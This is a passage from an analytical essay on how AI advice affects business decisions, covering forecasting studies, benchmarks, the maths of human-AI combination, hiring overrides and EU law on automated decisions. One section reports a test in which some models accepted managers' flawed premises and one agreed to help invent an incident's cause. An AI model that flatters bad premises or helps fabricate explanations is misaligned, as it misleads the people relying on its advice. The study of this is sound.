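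*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, February 2026 draft) raises the same objection to an earlier study that Csaszar worked on. In that study, a model's scores for startup pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with venture capitalists' scores, but the model and the venture capitalists could have shared the same biases. The 2026 paper therefore compares predictions with actual outcomes.

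### The venture tournament

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for new products. All had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarised each project in about 500 words, leaving out its name and how much it had raised. They published everyone's predictions before the results were known.

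Each of 19 models compared every possible pair of 30 projects and predicted which project would raise more money. Each pair was presented in both orders to cancel any preference for the first project, giving 870 comparisons per model. Projects were ranked by how many of their 58 comparisons they won.

The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, had each make three comparisons, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without any technology, while being filmed.

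| Judge | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The managers probably scored poorly partly because they shared some mistaken ideas about what attracts money. Noise alone doesn't explain the score, because each project's rank drew on about 70 of their opinions, which should have averaged out much of the noise. But the managers recognised the biggest successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much.

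That measure depends heavily on luck, though. Two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the top five. Anyone who put both in their first five did very well, whatever else they chose.

### How much better the models were

With only 30 projects, all the correlations are imprecise. The gap between Gemini and the best investor was 0.29, and Csaszar and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001).

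Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the highest score in a large group is usually partly luck. A company has to choose its model before the results come in, so the average correlation for all 19 models, 0.51, is a fairer estimate of what it would have got by choosing at random. That is still higher than the best investor's score, but only slightly. A model's general reputation would not have helped much with the choice, since Claude models came near the bottom.

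Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 new projects, without human participants. Gemini fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini from 0.71 to 0.49, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.69. The new projects were harder to rank because more of them raised almost nothing, so luck in the first round explains only part of the fall. The order of the models from best to worst had a correlation of 0.54 between the two tests. A single trial on past projects would therefore help a company avoid the worst models but wouldn't reliably identify the best.

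A very simple rule would also have done well. It ranks every project that Kickstarter lists under apps, software or web below every other project, and treats the projects within each group as equal. Using the amounts in the paper, the rule has a rank correlation with the money raised of about 0.63 in the first test and 0.58 in the second. It has the advantage of hindsight, as the best model does, but it beats every human judge in the tournament. This suggests that much of the task was knowing that Kickstarter's backers prefer gadgets to apps. A model that applies this knowledge in all 870 comparisons may well beat an investor who gets absorbed in the merits of each pitch.

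### Why pooling did not help

Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Combining the three best models' rankings gave 0.69. Only one pair, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, had a higher correlation (0.77) than its better member alone, and chance could explain the difference.

In the sales forecasts, by contrast, an equal mix of manager and model beat both. Those managers could know things about their business that were missing from the model's data, whereas the investor and Gemini had read the same 500 words. When one judge is much more accurate and the other has no extra information, an equal mix mainly adds the less accurate judge's errors.

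Csaszar and colleagues conclude that adding human judgement as a final filter can make such rankings worse. That is true if the company already knows which judge is better. If it didn't know whether to trust Gemini or the investor, mixing their judgements would have been sensible, because the mix scored 0.67, much closer to the better score than to the worse one.

The tournament also differs from the study by Doshi and colleagues, in which pooling did help. They started from single evaluations, which are noisy. In the tournament, each project's rank already combined 58 comparisons, so there was less noise left to remove. When Csaszar and colleagues ran four of the models ten times each on the second set of projects and pooled the runs, the average correlation hardly changed.

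### Advice to executives

Ranking projects by a single number is a small part of management. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on open-ended questions that a European executive might ask. For example, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. Forty-seven specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote the 413 questions from cases they had worked on. Each question came with their checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should contain.

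Two specialists graded each answer without knowing its source. A model "solved" a question if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of the local market. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most questions, at 56.9%. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and Mistral Large, the weakest of the six models, solved 18.4%.

The specialists also wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions. These answers solved 92.4%, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5 on the same 33 questions.

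The gap is large, but the design favoured the specialists in two ways. They wrote the questions and checklists as well as the model answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. They also rewrote each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This removed questions that were easy for AI, so the 56.9% score doesn't mean that AI fails at 43% of what executives ask.

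Some checklists also included items the question didn't mention. The one for the grocery memo required a comparison of labour costs with and without the Italian expansion, and a breakdown of investment over five years. An executive who wanted those figures could have asked for them, but the question didn't, and one model's memo met only about a quarter of the checklist.

Other measures depend less on the checklist. On the general qualities, the specialists averaged 4.33 out of 5 and Fable 5 averaged 4.04, a much smaller gap. But when graders ranked all seven answers to a question, they put the specialist's first 74% of the time and Fable 5's 9% of the time. The rankings are better evidence that the specialists' answers were better, although the graders also had the checklist in front of them when ranking.

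The grading was noisy as well. One grader gave the grocery memo 5 out of 5 for practical usefulness and the other gave it 2. Across the study, the two graders' general scores correlated at only 0.29. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the ranking of the models fairly reliable, but a company that asked one executive to judge one AI memo would learn very little.

Arnal and colleagues work for Sovrano AI, the company that ran the study. Their results support the conclusion that people who know the case write better answers than the leading models on questions chosen to be difficult for AI. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that the leading models fall short of the standard European executives need.

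### Vague questions and bad premises

Executives often leave out something important when they ask for advice. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, March 2026) examines what happens when they do. The researchers wrote 30 management problems, each with three of four types of ambiguity. These types included vague terms, such as "broad market adoption", and conflicts between two goals.

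Four models had to name the three types in each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3%. These figures overstate the models' skill, because a model that picked three of the four types at random would be right 75% of the time. Corrected for chance in the way kappa does, Gemini scores 0.82 and DeepSeek 0.33.

Management researchers then answered the questions Gemini had raised about each problem, and Gemini gave advice on the original and the clarified versions. Claude graded the advice from 1 to 5. Clarification raised the score for respecting the manager's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. Some of that gain is expected, because a constraint is easier to respect once someone has spelled it out. The score for how practical the advice seemed did not change significantly, so a manager can't tell from a clear, confident plan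 that the AI understood the question.

To check Claude's grades, the researchers had 16 practising managers rate some of the same advice. The average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.158, partly because they gave nearly everything high marks. Claude's grades had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. Comparing these two figures exaggerates Claude's advantage, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. Given how much the managers agreed, one manager's ratings would have a correlation of roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so Claude's grades still matched the group's average better than a typical manager's ratings would.

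The researchers also tested whether models would go along with a manager's bad premise, a form of flattery. They used three scenarios:

- A product meant to relieve loneliness around the world had to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude objected.
- A company had to move half of its bottle customers to tubes without selling fewer bottles. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 noted the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek accepted the order.
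- A manager had to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline. Every model except DeepSeek refused.

Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, and the bottle problem isn't strictly impossible, because new customers could replace those who switch. Three of the four models refused to help with a lie. But three accepted the senseless target in the first scenario, which is probably the more worrying case for most companies. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that people must check AI advice for such errors. The manager who set the target is badly placed to notice its flaws, so a colleague should do the checking. It also helps to ask the model what is wrong with the target before asking for a plan to meet it.

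### Equal information and local knowledge

The lens model helps explain why AI did so well in the venture tournament and so badly in EuroExec. A person can beat a consistent rule by knowing something relevant that the rule leaves out. That was almost impossible in the tournament, because everybody read the same anonymous summary, and even an investor who had once worked with a project's founders could not have recognised them. Success depended on weighting each fact suitably and consistently across all 30 projects, which suits a model.

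EuroExec's specialists knew their cases at first hand, so their checklists could include steps that an outsider might overlook, such as consulting the works council, the employees' elected body, before a staffing decision in Germany. A model may have the general rule but no record that this council blocked a similar plan last year. Local experience is useful only if the manager has had the chance to learn from results, but when it is, a model's consistency cannot make up for the facts it lacks.

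The evidence for one half of this explanation is stronger than for the other. The tournament compared predictions with money people paid. EuroExec compared answers with what specialists thought a good answer should contain, and nobody knows whether following their advice would have earned more. A fairer test would give managers and models the same real decisions, let the managers use what they know, and wait for the results.

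Until somebody runs such a test, a company can divide the work according to whether the relevant facts are in the file. If it receives 200 proposals on the same form, it can have a model compare them in pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and check the ranking against earlier proposals whose results it knows. If it has to decide which of two factories to close, the managers of both should first write down what the accounts leave out, such as a key customer who depends on one site. The model can then take those facts into account, and other people can check them.

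## What happens when advice reaches the person who decides

An AI adviser can affect a decision only through the person who receives the advice. An underwriter may ignore a good recommendation, follow a bad one, or compromise between the recommendation and their own judgement, and a colleague may respond differently to the same advice.

### The weight on advice

For numerical estimates, researchers measure how much advice influences a person with the weight on advice, w. This is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. If a planner expects sales of 1,000 units, the AI forecasts 1,400 and the planner settles on 1,120, w is 120/400 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

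Suppose the person's estimates have a typical error of H, the AI's have a typical error of A, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of ρ. (A typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error.) The squared error of the final estimate is then, on average,

(1 − w)²H² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)ρHA

The first two terms are the person's and the AI's own errors, reduced by the weights. The third is larger when they tend to make the same mistakes. The weight that minimises the total is

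best w = (H² − ρHA) / (H² + A² − 2ρHA)

With H = 10, A = 8 and ρ = 0.3, this is (100 − 24) / (164 − 48), or about 0.66. The table gives the typical error of the final estimate for this and other weights, and for a higher correlation.

| Weight on the AI | Error if ρ = 0.3 | Error if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.3 | 8.05 | 9.04 |
| 0.5 | 7.28 | 8.54 |
| 0.66 | 7.09 | 8.26 |
| 0.9 | 7.56 | 8.02 |
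| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

If ρ is 0.3, combining the person's estimate with the AI's can be more accurate than using either alone. But a cautious person who gives the AI's estimate a weight of only 0.3 will be slightly less accurate than the AI alone. If ρ is 0.8, the person can't do better than to adopt the AI's figure.

The limit of 0.8 is the ratio of the AI's error to the person's, A/H, which is 8/10 in the example. If the AI's advice has a weight of 1 and the person shifts a small share, v, back to their own judgement, the AI's part of the squared error falls by about 2vA² and the shared part rises by about 2vρHA. The person's own part, v²H², is negligible when v is small. The shift therefore helps only if ρHA is less than A², which means ρ must be below A/H.

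A more accurate AI makes this condition harder to meet. If the AI's typical error falls to 4 and nothing else changes, ρ has to be below 0.4. At ρ = 0.3 the person can still help, but the best mix only lowers the error from 4 to 3.98. An even split, which worked well with the weaker AI, now gives an error of 5.9.

The weight also affects how much noise remains. If two underwriters both give the advice a weight of 0.5, a gap of $2,000 between their own quotes shrinks to $1,000. But different weights can add noise. If both would have quoted $10,000 and the AI proposes $14,000, an underwriter who gives the advice a weight of 0.2 quotes $10,800, while one who gives it a weight of 0.8 quotes $13,200.

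### How much weight people give

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, used a forecasting game to measure how much weight people give to advice. Sixty-nine participants, who played as part of a university course, forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, then saw a recommendation and gave a final forecast. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from a city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

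When the researchers fitted one weight to all the forecasts for each source of advice, they got 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the expert. Calculating a weight for each forecast and then averaging gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The first method gives more influence to forecasts that were far from the advice, so people probably moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether people preferred AI or human advice.

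These weights would be reasonable for the adviser in the table, and the participants' final forecasts were more accurate than their first ones. But the same weights can be far too low for a different adviser.

Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and others. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did about as well on average as those without. They changed their assessments in response to the AI but seem to have given it too little weight compared with their own judgement.

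They also failed to allow for the fact that they and the AI often had the same information. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not before seeing the scan, and 80% likely afterwards. The AI's estimate from the same scan is also 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, and the radiologist could be 94% sure. If both have noticed the same shadow, the right answer is still about 80%.

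Moehring says that a slightly weaker AI can be better for the team if it relies on information the person doesn't have. The formula gives the same result. If the person's error is 10 (H = 10), an AI with an error of 8 and a correlation of 0.7 between its errors and the person's can lower the team's error to 7.9 at best. An AI with an error of 9 and a correlation of 0.2 can lower it to 7.3. A company that chooses its adviser by test scores alone would buy the first AI.

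### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

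The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people working alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

Two tasks from one earlier study illustrate the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. If people and the AI made independent errors on the birds, at least one of them was right about 95% of the time, so to reach 90% people must have been good at choosing between the two answers.

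Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That may be true, but people could produce some of the same pattern without that skill, by giving the AI's advice the same low weight in every case. If the person's error is 8 and the AI's is 10, a weight of 0.3 on the AI's advice gives an error of 7.1, lower than either alone. If the errors are reversed, the same weight gives 8.05, slightly worse than the AI alone.

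The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI systems to find and read the studies, and its October 2026 version covers 420 papers. The results were similar, in that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

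The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the AI systems' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models because they take time to appear. Newer models are more accurate, which should widen the gap between the AI alone and a person who gives its advice too little weight.

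"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because a company may not know in advance which is better. If it cannot find out, a combination that performs slightly worse than the better one may be a sensible choice.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In principle, people who override an adviser add information it lacks. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

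After a location adopted the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer than they otherwise would have. That matters in these jobs because the typical employee left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

The researchers measured overrides by counting exceptions, meaning pairs of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one. They divided this count by the largest number possible. Suppose three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow hire was chosen ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

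Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with the hires of other managers at the same location. If these managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have been better. There was also no sign that they had accepted shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since their hires did not complete more work per hour at the firms that recorded it.

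This is fairly strong evidence that many of the overrides were mistakes or reflected the managers' own preferences. But the firms did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and the data don't include job offers. Some green applicants may have turned the job down, in which case a manager who then hired a yellow applicant was not making an exception. Hoffman and colleagues tried several ways of limiting this problem.

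The result also concerns managers who override often, so it doesn't follow that a firm should ban exceptions. A manager's first few overrides may be well founded and the rest hunches. A firm could allow each manager only a few overrides, which would force managers to save them for the cases where they feel surest. Similarly, merchants' overrides at the car parts retailer lost money overall but made money on products with growing sales.

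### Suggestions to support agents

Advice seems to have worked better in customer support, where AI suggests what an employee might write to a customer. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support employees at a company that sells business software. With suggestions from a system built on GPT-3, the employees resolved 15% more problems per hour.

The gains went mostly to less skilled agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. Agents with two months' experience and AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones, so a customer's experience depended less on which agent answered.

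The agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Those who followed the most gained nearly 25%, and those who followed the fewest gained 10%, though agents who saw more benefit may have chosen to follow more. Among the best agents, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly, yet these agents followed more suggestions over time.

The company introduced the AI gradually and not at random, so a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba provides a better test. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, followed 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom received AI suggestions for four weeks in early 2024. Each suggestion gave a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution.

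The suggestions made agents faster and raised their average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They did not reduce the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which stayed at 39% for the agents who had the AI. Ni and colleagues point out that the AI could not give agents new powers. For example, an agent who isn't allowed to grant refunds still can't grant one after diagnosing the customer's problem better.

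Here too the gap between agents narrowed, but partly because the top agents did worse. Access to the AI raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the agents who had previously been rated lowest and lowered them by 0.28 points for those who had been rated highest. The top agents' customers also came back more often.

The size of these effects is hard to believe. The lowest-rated agents used the AI in 39% of their chats, so the estimate implies that using it in every chat would raise their ratings by more than two points out of five. Extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average anyway, and if the analysis did not fully remove this drift, the true narrowing is smaller. However, Brynjolfsson's study also found that quality fell slightly among the best agents.

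The top agents at Alibaba used the AI least, so their problem was not that they followed too much bad advice. They seem to have used the time the AI saved to switch to other customers, which left the first customer waiting. A manager who saw only the average results would have missed this. It may be better to let the best agents work without suggestions, or at least to show them their own ratings from before and after they got the AI.

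It isn't clear how far the narrowing extends to other work. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that beginners tend to gain most on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones is mixed. They add that some of the gains may come from people pasting in the AI's answer unchanged. At Alibaba, agents sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. When people in a group do this, their answers become more alike because the same AI wrote them.

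### Visible mistakes and fluent advice

People sometimes stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. This is understandable but often leads to worse decisions. If errors follow a bell curve and the AI and the person have the typical errors of 8 and 10 used earlier, the AI will miss by more than 16 about 5% of the time and the person about 11% of the time. Somebody who abandons the AI after such a miss is switching to human judgement, which misses by that much about twice as often.

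A mistake can still be a good reason to trust the AI less on similar cases, but not on all cases. If it misreads one contract with an unusual clause, it may well misread the next one like it.

Ni and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output, understood how it worked or saw the task as objective. However, each adjustment can bring back some of the noise in people's judgments. A company could limit this by letting people change a figure freely within a narrow range and asking for a reason for any larger change.

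People can also follow advice too readily, especially when it comes with a well-written argument. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

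Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry, and they followed the advice more often when it came with reasons. The institute presents the higher failure rate as greater rigour, but the summary gives no results for how the entries later performed, so it is unclear whether the extra rejections were weak entries. The figures would look the same if GPT-4 were too harsh and its explanations made people too harsh as well.

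Advice can also make people answer when they should admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people could earn money for being accurate. The money did make participants withhold judgement more often and ask for AI advice less often. An "I don't know" helps a manager see which cases need more work, so a form that asks for a decision should include it as an option.

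But people can find advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet the three groups made similar donations. A company that wants to know how much its staff rely on an adviser should therefore look at their decisions rather than a satisfaction survey.

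Staff who can choose their own adviser may choose one that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who picked AI advisers for new tasks moved towards those whose recommendations matched their own values. That is reasonable for personal decisions. But in forecasting, an adviser that shares its user's assumptions will also share the user's errors, so by the formula, combining their forecasts improves accuracy little.

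### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Alibaba's agents were only slightly more likely to follow advice when it was right than when it was wrong. The top agents used 19.7% of suggestions whose diagnosis matched the one they later recorded, and 15.5% of those that didn't match. For the weakest agents, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%. Even these gaps may overstate how well agents told good advice from bad, because an agent who accepts a diagnosis is also more likely to record it.

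One popular remedy is to state how confident the AI is. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither stated confidence nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But the studies with explanations differed in kind from those without, so the explanations may not have caused the gain. Explanations could also improve results just by making people follow a good adviser more often, even if people still can't tell its good advice from its bad.

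An AI's stated confidence can help the person deciding only if it is lower when the AI is wrong than when it is right. An organisation should check whether this holds in its own past cases before showing confidence percentages to its decision-makers.

### Advising only when it pays

An AI could also offer advice only when it is likely to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts what the person already thinks, and that contradictions take time to resolve. Their system estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, and how likely the person is to accept the advice. It withholds the advice if the expected benefit doesn't justify the time needed to resolve the contradiction.

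For example, suppose a wrong loan decision costs $1,000 and reconsidering a decision takes $50 of an officer's time. When the AI flags a disagreement, officers switch to its recommendation half the time, whether or not it is right. If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, flagging one gains 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) × $1,000 = $200 on average, well above the $50. If it is right in only 52%, the gain is $20, which is less than the $50, so the AI should not flag the disagreement.

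Wolczynski and colleagues found that their system added more value than ordinary advisers, but they tested it on real data with simulated people. If real officers learn that the AI gives advice only when its recommendation differs from theirs, they may take a lack of advice as approval when the AI was in fact uncertain.

The method also needs records of each person's past judgements and reactions to advice. A small firm won't have enough of these to tailor the advice to individuals, though it could still switch off advice for types of case where the AI has performed poorly.

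### Judging first

Wolczynski and colleagues study an arrangement in which the expert makes a judgement before seeing the AI's. One commercial system for reading chest X-rays, for example, gives its advice after the doctor's first interpretation. This order keeps the expert's first judgement independent of the AI's, so the two are less likely to share errors. It also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone.

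The drawback is that the person has to do the whole job every time, so the AI saves no effort. Someone who has already committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, and so may give the advice too little weight. Liu and Sinchaisri had all their participants judge first, so their experiment doesn't show which order produces better decisions.

A firm can get part of the benefit with less work by asking staff for a first judgement, before they see the AI's advice, on only a random sample of cases. The sample is enough to measure how noisy their judgements would be without the AI and how they respond to its advice.

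The advice should also be easy to reach after people have made their first judgement. In a later part of the forecasting game, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one. The longer codes came later, so boredom may explain some of the fall. Still, an adviser that requires a separate login will probably reach only some of the staff, and chance will determine which cases it reaches.

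### Automating the clear cases

A company can let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and give people the rest, instead of having a person review everything. Moehring suggests this for settings where the AI's confidence is high. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims. The AI is confident about 700 and right on 99% of those, but it is right on only 70% of the other 300. A person would be right on 85% of the 300. The AI alone would get 903 claims right, and dividing the claims would raise that to 948. Nobody has to work out when to override the AI, because each claim is assigned to either the AI or a person.

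The evidence for dividing work between people and AI is promising but thin. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. In their newer analysis, studies with some division of labour had better results than those without, though they warn that these studies may also differ in other ways.

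The insurer also has to keep checking that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. If customers start making different kinds of claims, accuracy on the 700 clear claims could fall from 99% to 90% while the AI reports the same confidence as before, and no employee would see the errors. The insurer would find the problem by having a person judge a random sample of these claims without seeing the AI's decisions.

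### The cost of checking

The more accurate an AI becomes, the fewer errors a reviewer finds. If each file takes five minutes to review and the AI makes an error in one file out of ten, a careful reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes. If the AI makes an error in one file out of 200, the reviewer finds one about every 17 hours. It is hard to stay alert for that long, and the reviewer will be tempted to stop reading the files.

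Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at Wharton, treats getting employees to review an AI's work carefully as a problem of pay. Suppose careful review catches 80% of errors and takes effort that an employee values at $5 per file. If 10% of files contain an error, the bonus for each error found has to be at least $5 / (0.1 × 0.8) = $62.50 to make the effort worthwhile. If 0.5% do, it has to be at least $1,250. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that a firm might therefore rationally let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps employees attentive.

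The firm seems to have better options than buying a worse AI. It could plant some files with known errors among the real ones, which would give reviewers something to find and show who is still reading. It could also review fewer files more carefully. If a mistake costs $400, reviewing a file with a 0.5% chance of containing one saves $1.60 on average, less than the $5 the review costs. Reviewing only the files with a 5% chance saves an average of $16 each.

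### Lost skill

People who always follow an adviser may forget how to work without it, but Brynjolfsson's study offers some reassurance. During occasional outages of the AI system, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The effect grew with the length of time they had used the system, which suggests they had learned from it.

However, this was true of agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start but not of those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long the chats took, not whether the agents solved the problems. Most of the agents were still learning the job. These results don't show what happens to an underwriter with 20 years' experience, who has less to learn and more skill to lose, after several years of accepting the AI's price.

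The support company trained the AI on its best agents' conversations. If those agents increasingly send what the AI suggests, it will also have fewer new solutions to learn from. Wharton Human AI Research mentions occasionally taking the AI away to maintain people's skills. Doing so on randomly chosen days would also let the company check whether staff are getting better or worse at working without it, rather than depending on an unplanned outage to find out.

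### Testing the arrangement

Organisations tend to overestimate how well their people and AI work together, Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The article recommends a randomised experiment comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. If it is too risky to let the AI act alone, a company can record what the AI would have decided and compare that with the outcome, provided the outcome becomes known whatever the decision.

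For each case, the company needs the person's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the result. Suppose it has these for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the person and the AI disagreed on 200 of them.

| | AI was right | Person was right |
|---|---|---|
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 75 | 25 |
| Person kept the first answer | 55 | 45 |

On these 200 cases, people alone would have been right 70 times, the AI alone 130 times and the two together 120 times. The firm would have done better to follow the AI every time, because people were right in only 45 of their 100 overrides. A manager who compared the team only with people alone would see a large improvement and miss this. Before requiring people to follow the AI, the firm should look for a type of case in which the overrides were mostly right, and let people keep their discretion there.

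## When the law treats advice as a decision, and who is liable

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's AI to score job applicants from 0 to 100. A 56-year-old bookkeeper who would do the job well gets 31. The hiring manager has the authority to invite the bookkeeper to an interview anyway, but rejects them after seeing the score. The vendor argues that it only supplied a score, and the employer argues that a person made the decision.

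In the US and Europe, a private employer can generally choose the weaker candidate, so the bookkeeper has no claim just because the rejection was a mistake. Noise in hiring rarely breaks the law by itself. The bookkeeper has a better case if the score disadvantaged older applicants, or if the employer skipped a procedure that the law requires for automated decisions. Whether the law required such a procedure often depends on whether the score counts as advice or as a decision.

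### A credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A manager's signature may not be enough to take the bookkeeper's refusal outside this rule. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument against applying the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

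A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

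An agency in this position may produce such scores only if a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to ask for human intervention and contest the result. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

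The same reasoning should cover the bookkeeper's score if managers almost always refuse people with low scores. It is less clear who would have to give the explanation. SCHUFA decided for itself how to score people, but many hiring vendors process data on an employer's instructions, in which case the GDPR places most of these duties on the employer.

The judgment also leaves open where advice becomes a decision. The court took "almost all cases" from the German court, so it did not have to decide whether 90% or 70% would be enough. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. A vendor's legal position can therefore depend on how its customers' managers behave, which the vendor may be unable to observe.

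If the employer had built the scoring system itself, the dispute would be about whether its manager was genuinely involved in the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted before the judgment require the involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

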